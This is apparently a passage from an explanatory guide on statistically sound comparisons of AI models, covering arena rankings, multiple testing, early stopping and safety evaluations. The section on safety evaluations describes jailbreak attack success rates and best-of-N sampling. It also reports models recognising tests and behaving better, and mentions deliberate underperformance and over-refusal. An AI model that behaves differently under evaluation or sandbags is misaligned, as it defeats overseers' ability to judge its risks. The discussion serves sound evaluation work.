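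If rewriting changes the winner on 20% of prompts, the second round needs about 630 prompts to detect a 5-point shift in the win rate with 80% power. An easier check is whether the judge rewards padding. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests this with pairs in which one answer is known to be worse, lengthening only that answer by about 50% with redundant phrasing and no new facts. If the judge then switches to the padded answer, length is affecting its verdicts.

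### Checking the facts separately

Neither adjusting for style nor rewriting answers shows whether an answer is true. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were longer and that models that won more votes tended to score worse on the safety-critical criteria.

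In a separate fact check, a subject expert, or a program with an answer key, marks the serious errors in each answer. This can show a difference between the models more clearly than the votes do. Suppose that in the 43–37 example an expert finds a serious error only in A's answer on 12 prompts and only in B's on three. The exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.035, so the difference in errors is significant even though the difference in votes is not, and the voters may have slightly preferred the model that made serious errors more often.

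### Choosing a method

| Method | When it is worth the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | Always, and sufficient if the question is which answers people like | Includes every effect of style |
| Style control | When there are thousands of votes, or a coefficient from similar voters and prompts | May remove real quality |
| Rewriting both answers | When the raw and adjusted results disagree and the decision depends on which is right | Needs a second round of votes and may alter the content |
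| Fact check | When errors are costly or judges are unlikely to notice them | Takes expert time |

Style control takes almost no extra work once the votes exist, so an arena has little reason to leave it out, but the adjusted result shouldn't replace the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings together, with the adjustments chosen in advance, and the same practice suits a comparison of two models. The report should list the style features it adjusts for, because an adjustment for length and formatting doesn't correct for tone or confidence.

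If the raw and adjusted intervals for model A's win rate both lie above 50%, A's lead doesn't depend on the style features in the adjustment. To claim parity, the tester needs both intervals to lie inside the equivalence margin. If the raw and adjusted results favor different models, the tester should report that the winner depends on how much style counts, and should run a fact check or a rewriting test before recommending either model for its content.

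## Ranking many models, testing many variants and stopping early

A sound test of two models can still mislead if the tester had many chances to get a striking result and reported the best one. A table of ten models contains 45 pairs, a developer may try dozens of variants before a release, and a tester who checks results as they come in can stop when they look favorable. The usual 5% error rate doesn't hold in any of these cases.

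### Forty-five pairs among ten models

Suppose ten equally good models answer the same benchmark. If we test all 45 pairs at the 5% threshold, about two differences will look significant on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. That chance rises to 90% if judges compare each pair on its own set of prompts.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must fall below 0.05/45, or 0.0011. Holm's correction gives the same protection and sometimes detects more differences:

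1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that misses its threshold, and treat it and all larger ones as not significant.

With either method, the chance of any false claim in the table is at most 5%. But detecting a true win rate of 55% with 80% power at the Bonferroni threshold takes about 1,680 votes per pair instead of 785. A tester who cares about only one pair needs only the 785 votes if they name that pair beforehand.

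Kotawala checked whether public leaderboards have enough questions to support the gaps they show. He calls a gap unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than the paired sample-size formula requires to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Comparing each pair of five small models on four Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks gave 40 comparisons, of which 11 were unresolved. These were all seven comparisons with gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. A Bonferroni correction raised the count to 14.

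Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were unresolved. The count rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject, and other groupings gave counts from five to nine. Like the design effect earlier, the higher count applies only to claims that extend beyond the benchmark's 14 subjects.

Kotawala cautions that an unresolved gap does not mean that the models are equal. That claim needs an equivalence test. An unresolved gap may still be statistically significant, because his criterion amounts to requiring a p-value below about 0.005. For example, the eighth and ninth models on MMLU-Pro were 0.86 points apart. By his figures, resolving that gap takes about 13,100 questions, more than the benchmark's 12,032, but the p-value is about 0.007.

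### Rank bands

A rank band gives the best and worst ranks the data allow for a model. Arena publishes this band, which it calls the rank spread, next to each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. The intervals for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon overlap, so either could rank above the other.

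If the intervals are ordinary 95% intervals, this rule is stricter than a pairwise test but doesn't correct for the number of models. Among ten equally good models with equally precise ratings, at least one pair of intervals would fail to overlap about 15% of the time. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a method that does correct for the number of models. The method computes intervals for the differences between models, makes them wide enough to hold for all pairs at once, and counts only the pairs whose interval excludes zero.

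Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, repeatedly redrew the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and ranked all 173 entries each time to build a band of ranks for each entry. Two entries shared the lead with 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of the redraws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. They put models in the same tier when their bands share a rank. The leading tier held 13 models with 80% bands and 24 with 95% bands, so a report that uses tiers should state the level. Each redraw had 268 tasks instead of 500, which probably makes the bands somewhat too wide.

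### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed those votes and recalculated the ratings to confirm the change.

| Source of human votes | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
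|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4, separated by a tiny gap. Removing two votes was enough to close it. Both votes recorded losses by the second-placed version, to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and a loss to a much weaker model lowers a Bradley-Terry rating more than a loss to an equal.

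The result shows that first place was practically undecided, so a headline naming the leader would have had almost no support. Rank bands help, but they don't remove the sensitivity to a few votes. When Huang and colleagues ranked the Chatbot Arena models by confidence intervals instead, removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

It does not show that the two votes were wrong or that the ratings were far off. Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. When they instead removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed the same in 77% of trials, and on the other arenas it never changed.

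The percentages also make large datasets look fragile. In a two-model test with 57,477 votes, a lead of about 470 votes would be just significant, and removing 0.8% of the votes would erase it. A lead can therefore be statistically significant and still disappear when 1% of the votes are removed. The method is most useful for finding influential votes to inspect. If testers deleted those votes because they looked odd, they would be choosing the data by its effect on the result.

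### Why the best score is usually too high

The top model in a table is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to fall when someone tests it again. Xu and colleagues call this the winner's curse and estimate that it inflated the leading score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and were largest for benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

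They checked the estimates by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The leaders' scores were off by an average of 2.4 points before correction and 0.7 after it.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Increases that small are weak evidence of progress, though they may still have been real improvements, because the previous leader's score was probably inflated too.

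A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best creates the same inflation. If the variants are equally good and each has its own test, the average inflation depends only on the number of variants and the standard error. The table shows the average inflation for the running example's 80 votes (standard error 5.6 points) and for 3,000 arena votes (standard error about 6 rating points, inferred from Arena's published intervals).

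| Variants tested | Average inflation of the best | With 80 votes each | With 3,000 arena votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors | 3 points of win rate | 3 rating points |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors | 9 points | 9 rating points |
| 27 | 2.0 standard errors | 11 points | 12 rating points |
| 50 | 2.2 standard errors | 13 points | 13 rating points |

If a developer compares 27 variants with an equally good rival, using 80 votes for each, the top-scoring variant will win about 61% of its votes on average. At least one variant will show a significant win about 37% of the time. Retesting the chosen variant on fresh prompts removes the inflation in its win rate, if the developer reports only the new result.

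### Llama 4 Maverick in the arena

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement cited an arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That version, which ranked second and gave expressive, emoji-filled answers, was not the released model. The software developer Simon Willison at first mistook it for the released model in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*.

In a response quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena, as Arena was then called, said that Meta should have made clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. Meta had labeled the experimental version as optimized for conversation, and the arena's rules did not specifically forbid testing customized models, as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out.

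The main problem was that voters had rated an experimental version that differed from the model Meta released. Collecting new votes for that version would have removed any inflation from lucky selection, but it would not have fixed this mismatch.

### The Leaderboard Illusion and the arena's reply

Later that month, Shivalika Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the arena before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. They found none from academic labs. Several of them worked at Cohere, which also enters models in the arena.

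"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that choosing the best of many private scores inflates a developer's rating. In its simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. LMArena's own simulation put it at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 13 in the table above. The accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers' simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

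The objection is largely right about the 50-point gain. A gain that large from 20 variants implies that their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is several times the sampling error after 3,000 votes, so most of the gain would come from real differences between the variants. But these are differences in arena appeal, and selecting for them can still mislead readers who take the ranking as a measure of general ability. It also favors a developer who can try 27 variants over one who enters a single model.

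LMArena also replied that the identical copies' intervals overlap, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing policy was secret. LMSYS (2024) had published rules in March 2024 that let developers test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately, so Singh and colleagues were wrong to call private testing itself undisclosed. However, LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

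A developer that tests more private variants also collects more prompts and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model as judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

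The rules have since changed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, still allows developers to test several variants, but marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. LMArena had originally planned to do this only for developers who tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer who wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

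The effect of fresh votes depends on how Arena combines them with the old ones. If a score is inflated by 12 points in the first 3,000 votes, counting all votes equally reduces the inflation to 6 points after another 3,000, while using only the fresh votes removes it at once. Arena's newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these rules. Singh and colleagues had recommended limiting the number of variants and requiring developers to publish every private score, but neither version does so.

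### Stopping when the result looks good

A 5% error rate applies to one test at a sample size chosen in advance. If a tester checks two equally good models at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the error rate rises to about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the rankings after every ten. Even with Holm's correction, which accounts for comparing many pairs of models but not for checking repeatedly, the rankings contained a false claim at some point in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned check, the figure was below 4%.

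Khosravi and Huo instead use a test that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. It tracks the capital of an imaginary gambler. For preference votes, suppose the gambler starts with one unit and bets 12% of their capital on model A in every vote. Each win for A multiplies the capital by 1.12, and each loss multiplies it by 0.88. If the models are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check the capital after every vote and declare A better once it reaches 20 units.

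In the running example, 43 wins and 37 losses leave the gambler with 1.15 units. After 430 wins and 370 losses, which would be a significant lead in a single planned test, the gambler has about 4. Even the best fixed stake, chosen with hindsight, would have produced only 9.5. Testers can't know the best stake in advance, so Khosravi and Huo average several gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%. In their simulation of the six equal models, this method made a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

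This freedom to stop reduces power. Kotawala calculates that on MMLU-Pro, a test valid at any stopping time needs about 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test. Resolving the gap between the fifth and sixth models then takes about 12,400 questions instead of 5,786. That is slightly more than the benchmark has, so the number of unresolved neighboring pairs rises from four to five.

When the differences between models are large, stopping early can save more testing than the stricter test adds. Khosravi and Huo replayed the results of 395 models on MMLU and stopped testing each model once it was clearly inside or outside the top three. This took 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most of the models were far from the top three, and the same procedure took 31% when applied to only the 20 best.

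A tester who needs only a few looks can schedule them in advance, which requires far fewer extra votes. With five evenly spaced looks, Pocock's rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each one. For a true win rate of 55% and 80% power, the maximum number of votes rises from 785 to about 965, but the test often ends sooner.

Arena prevents developers from ending a public model's test when its score peaks, because nobody can pause or end the test before the score appears. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased variant at any time.

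Early stopping can also make two models look equal when they are not. A tester who wants that result can stop after 80 prompts, while the interval still includes 50%, and report no significant difference. To stop early and claim equivalence, a tester needs an interval that is valid each time the results are checked, and has to continue until the whole interval lies inside the equivalence margin.

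## Comparing the safety of two models

A safety comparison tests which of two models is less likely to cause harm, for example by helping someone break into a company's network. It uses the same statistics as a capability comparison, but reliable conclusions are harder to reach. Serious failures are rare, so a test of ordinary size may record none for either model. Attackers also change their methods until something works, which a test with a fixed set of prompts doesn't capture. Wrongly concluding that a new model is as safe as an old one can be dangerous, because a developer or regulator may then drop some of the checks on the new model.

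### Tests without a single failure

Suppose a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests. A model that complied with 3% of such requests would still refuse all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the true failure rate could still be up to about 3%. The rule of three gives the same estimate by dividing three by the number of trials without a failure. The table lists how many trials are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a given limit.

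| Limit | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

These counts assume independent trials, not rewordings of the same few requests.

A model has to be far safer than the limit to pass reliably. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit in the middle row, would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 13,000.

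Comparing two models takes even more data. If one model fails five times in 100 trials and the other fails none of its 100, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.06). If one model fails on 1 in 1,000 requests and the other on 2 in 1,000, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 23,500 trials per model.

For rare harms, an equivalence margin is usually more meaningful as a ratio than as a difference. A margin of 5 percentage points may be sensible for a win rate, but it would treat failure rates of 0.1% and 4% as equivalent, although the second model fails 40 times as often. If two models have the same true failure rate, a tester needs about 26 failures from each to show with 80% power that the new model fails less than twice as often as the old one. At 1 failure in 1,000 trials, that means about 26,000 trials per model.

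### One attempt or fifty

Testers can make failures more common by attacking the models. They then report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as having drawn a harmful response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate often measures instead the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal.

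The number of attempts can affect the measured attack success rate more than the model or the attack does. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Two testers could therefore report rates of 2% and 64% for the same model if one attacks once per request and the other attacks 50 times.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2, an older Meta model. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for a rival. Their method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the one a scoring model rated most harmful, while the rival method drew only one. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment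 by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

They also tested the effect of repetition alone by sending Llama 2 another study's 160 harmful requests, undisguised, 50 times each at a high temperature. Their grader counted at least one response as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in the other study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

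A tester can't convert a single-attempt rate into a 50-attempt rate without knowing how the successes are spread across requests. In this invented example, the safer model depends on the number of attempts:

| | Success with one attempt | Success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: the attack works 2% of the time on every request | 2% | 64% |
| Model B: the attack always works on 10% of requests and never on the rest | 10% | 10% |

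Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 2. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% across most settings. But as the temperature rose, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and the success rate for 49 attempts increased.

The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. Someone whose account will be closed after a few suspicious requests has only a few tries, while someone running a downloaded model can make as many as their budget allows. Reporting both models' results at one, ten and 50 attempts covers both cases.

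### Kimi K3 and the simulated company network

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI (2026) published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. They tested whether it could carry out cyberattacks, so a higher score means a more dangerous capability. They concluded that K3 performed "significantly below" the most capable recent models.

One test was a cyber range, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

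| Model | Completed | 95% Wilson interval | Exact p-value against K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% | – |
| One of the best two | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 0.06 |
| The other | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | 0.02 |

Only the second comparison is significant at the 5% level. Together, the best two models completed the range in 13 of 20 runs, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 against K3, but they were singled out because they scored highest, so their lead is probably somewhat inflated. K3 very likely completes the range less often than the best models, but the size of the gap is unclear; against the model with seven completions, it could be from about 17 to 81 percentage points.

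K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. TechInformed notes that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. The difference of 11.5 steps therefore understates the gap in work completed. The evaluators give no interval for these averages.

A single success is enough to show that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own, once someone gives it the task and initial access. Ten failures would not have shown that it can't, because a model with a 26% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time.

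An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by trying again. If K3's true rate is 10%, nine attempts are about as likely to include a success as one attempt by a model with a 60% rate. This matters most where nobody is watching for failed attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show how K3 would do against a defended network.

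### Forty-one exploit tasks

The evaluators' other test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and it gets credit for the milestones it reaches along the way. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

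This difference is too large to be chance. If a model succeeds on 20 tasks where K3 fails, and K3 succeeds on none where the other model fails, the exact McNemar p-value is about 1 in 500,000. But the result doesn't show that K3 is incapable of such attacks. By the same calculation as for the 100 refusals, zero successes in 41 tasks is consistent with a success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. All the tasks involve one piece of software, so they are weak evidence about attacks on other software.

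The evaluation also ranks K3 above GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, a gap of about three tasks. If the tasks were scored pass or fail, a three-task lead would not be statistically significant even if K3 had solved every task that GLM-5.2 solved (p = 0.25). Partial credit may make the scores more precise than pass-or-fail scoring would, and K3 also got further on the cyber range (17 steps versus 11). The ranking is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that K3 trails the leading models.

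| Conclusion | Support from the evaluation |
|---|---|
| K3 can complete a simple network attack unaided | Strong, from one success |
| K3 is behind the best models at writing exploits for V8 | Strong |
| K3 completes the cyber range less often than the best models | Good, but the size of the gap is very uncertain |
| K3 is ahead of GLM-5.2 | Moderate |
| K3 is safer to release than the leading US models | None |

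The last conclusion does not follow because the evaluators switched off the US closed models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. They did this so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal using the public products might therefore get more help from K3, despite its weaker skills. Testing this would require a second comparison with every model's safeguards on and attackers trying to get past them.

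CAISI and UK AISI call their findings preliminary. They estimated K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, but they scored the other models on more tasks in more areas. UK AISI planned to run its wider set of cyber tests on K3 after the weights were released.

### What counts as a harmful response

A tester measuring attack success rates also has to define what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests mentioned above, which Chu and colleagues had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without an attack, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model. Many of them were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They judged seven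 of the others borderline and two clearly acceptable.

On requests like these, a model can get a worse safety score for being helpful. Testers can also favor one company if they take their definition of an unsafe response from its policy, because they then penalize responses that another model's developer permits.

Automated graders add their own errors, which affect safety comparisons more than most other comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally unsafe and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. The two middle rows of the table follow from their figures.

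| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses that the grader catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses that it wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

When harm is rare, the grader's false alarms make up most of the measured failure rate, because almost all the responses are harmless. Suppose both models fail 1% of the time and the grader catches 90% of the failures. If it wrongly flags 2% of one model's harmless responses and 5% of the other's, the measured rates are 2.9% and 5.9%, and the second model looks twice as unsafe. False alarms can also hide a difference. If the grader flags 5% of harmless responses from both models, true failure rates of 1% and 2% are measured as 5.9% and 6.7%.

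Such differences between models occur in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues (cited by Chouldechova and colleagues) found that two graders often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Ayyagari cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showing that superficial features of a response can change a safety grader's verdict.

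Checking every flagged response by hand removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures the grader missed. To find those, people also need to read a random sample of the responses the grader passed. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the passed responses could still be harmful. To show that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, people still need to check about 3,000 responses and find no failures, unless the tester already knows how often the grader misses one.

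### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and published the results in August alongside those for its own models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

The main test of resistance to attack used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguised versions each, or roughly 1,200 attempts per model. Because the versions of a question are related, the test provides less evidence than 1,200 independent attempts would. The headline score covers only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, or about 120.

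The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of this gap to grader errors, which were more common for the Claude models. For a request about how to conceal discrimination against tenants, the grader passed a response that opened with a refusal but failed one that did not refuse and listed only lawful ways to choose tenants.

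The correction is credible partly because it favored OpenAI's competitor, but the parity claim that followed goes further than the evidence. In its detailed findings, OpenAI attributes "the majority" of the gap to grader errors, which leaves some of it unexplained. In its summary, however, it says that the Claude models performed "on par" with o3 once these errors are taken into account. OpenAI gave no equivalence margin or corrected score. It also describes errors found among apparent failures, and a review limited to apparent failures would miss harmful responses that the grader had passed.

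The Claude models and o3 also tied with perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the true failure rate might be 3% or 0.03%.

### Unequal attacks

A model looks safer if attackers have put less effort into breaking it. For one of OpenAI's tests, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and the testers replayed those conversations to the Claude models. The Claude models did better than o3, as OpenAI expected, because the attackers had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. OpenAI warns that other models may have weaknesses that the test doesn't cover.

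Giving both models the same prompts is fair in a capability test but can be unfair in a safety test. A fairer method is to give separate teams the same time, budget and number of attempts to attack each model, then try each team's attacks on the other model. The original attacks test how well each model withstands an attacker who adapts to it, and reusing them tests how easily attacks transfer between models. The teams' skill and luck will vary, so one team per model is too few.

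Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that, in its half of the exercise, Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* notes that each company used its own procedures, so the two sets of results can't be combined into one ranking. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* quotes Anthropic's description of the science of such tests as "new and far from mature".

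In 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to agreeing on a successor to their 2025 tests. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the proposed agreement would be legally binding, cover only models already on sale and bar each company from keeping the other's data. Because the tests would cover only models already on sale, they could not inform the decision to release a model. If the ban on keeping data includes the models' responses, nobody could regrade them later, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it found the grader errors.

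Both companies are also expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026) reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). A shared standard could at least set how many attempts are allowed when measuring a reported success rate.

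### Refusals, incapacity and recognized tests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, which contained no harmful requests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements. A safety comparison therefore also needs a set of harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones. If a new model complies with half as many harmful requests but refuses twice as many harmless ones, it may only be more cautious about everything.

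A model can also appear safe because it doesn't understand the attack. OpenAI found that the Claude models sometimes resisted requests translated into rarely used languages, apparently because the models could not read those languages well. That protection will disappear as models improve, so an old model's test results may be a poor guide to its successor's resistance.

Some models recognize that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw signs of such recognition in 58% of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge*, a post on a small website. Suppose two models both fail 5% of the time when they don't suspect a test and never fail when they do. If one recognizes 58% of the tests and the other 20%, their measured failure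 rates are 2.1% and 4.0%. The first model looks about twice as safe, although the two would behave identically in real use.

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, running more trials doesn't correct for this. Testers can make the scenarios more realistic, compare each model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, and report how often each model mentions being tested. The last check misses a model that recognizes the test without mentioning it.

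### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU code

A comparison of two models can have legal consequences under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. It reduces their duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular large-scale risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

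A model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. On every relevant "light-weight" benchmark, the new model's score is "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, behavior or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

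The reference model must have completed the code's full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the code was published in July 2025. In either case, the company must also know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

If a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations of that risk before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company can also be exempt from publishing summaries. It still has to justify the finding that the model qualifies in its report to the EU's AI Office.

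The provision has a sensible purpose. A speaker in FAR.AI's *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it should not have to repeat most of the work. There are good reasons to expect the smaller models to be less dangerous, so the benchmarks only have to confirm it. A model with a new design or training method would need much stronger test results.

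### What test would support the finding

The phrase "within a negligible margin of error" can be read in two ways. A company could take it to mean that the new model's score is not significantly higher than the reference model's. Using a benchmark with fewer tasks would then make it easier for the new model to qualify. Suppose a benchmark has 41 tasks, the size of ExploitBench, and the two models get different results on a tenth of them. A one-sided test at the 5% level would miss a true increase of 8 points about half the time.

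The rest of the code supports the stricter reading, that the uncertainty itself must be negligible. The code requires companies to allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" and to run the benchmarks under its rules for model evaluations, which require scientific rigor. Its glossary lists large enough samples and measures of statistical power among the ways to demonstrate that rigor.

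On this reading, the company should run a non-inferiority test of safety. It sets a margin, which is the largest increase in dangerous capability that would not materially raise the risk, and the whole 90% confidence interval for the increase must lie below that margin. If the margin is 2 points and the models disagree on a tenth of the questions, the test needs about 1,550 questions per benchmark for 80% power. The 41-task benchmark could not support a margin smaller than about 8 points, even if both models had the same score.

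The code requires the new model to pass all the benchmarks. This protects against false claims, but an equally safe model will often fail. With ten independent benchmarks and 80% power on each, such a model would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,300 questions per benchmark. "Light-weight" benchmarks will rarely be that large, so companies will often have to rely on other evidence or go through the external evaluation.

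Unlike in an ordinary benchmark contest, a company that wants to qualify benefits from a low score, so it has little reason to find the instructions and tools that bring out the new model's full ability. The code addresses this by requiring companies to use the best available methods to draw out a model's abilities and to minimize the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. A fair comparison would have to put the same effort into both models.

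Low scores on dangerous capabilities don't show that the safeguards are equally strong. The code's third condition covers safeguards, but a company that hasn't compared them may not know of any difference. Stronger evidence would come from attacking both models with their safeguards on, using equal effort and the same number of attempts, and having people check the graders.

Companies may include safety comparisons between models in their own policies. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, published a template for company safety frameworks with a section on "similarly safe or safer models".

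The code also exempts a company from its requirements for protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The code sets no margin or test for this and doesn't say which capabilities count. A closed model could be worse than Kimi K3 at most tasks but better at writing exploits, and a comparison of overall scores could still exempt the company from protecting it.

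## What a comparison should report

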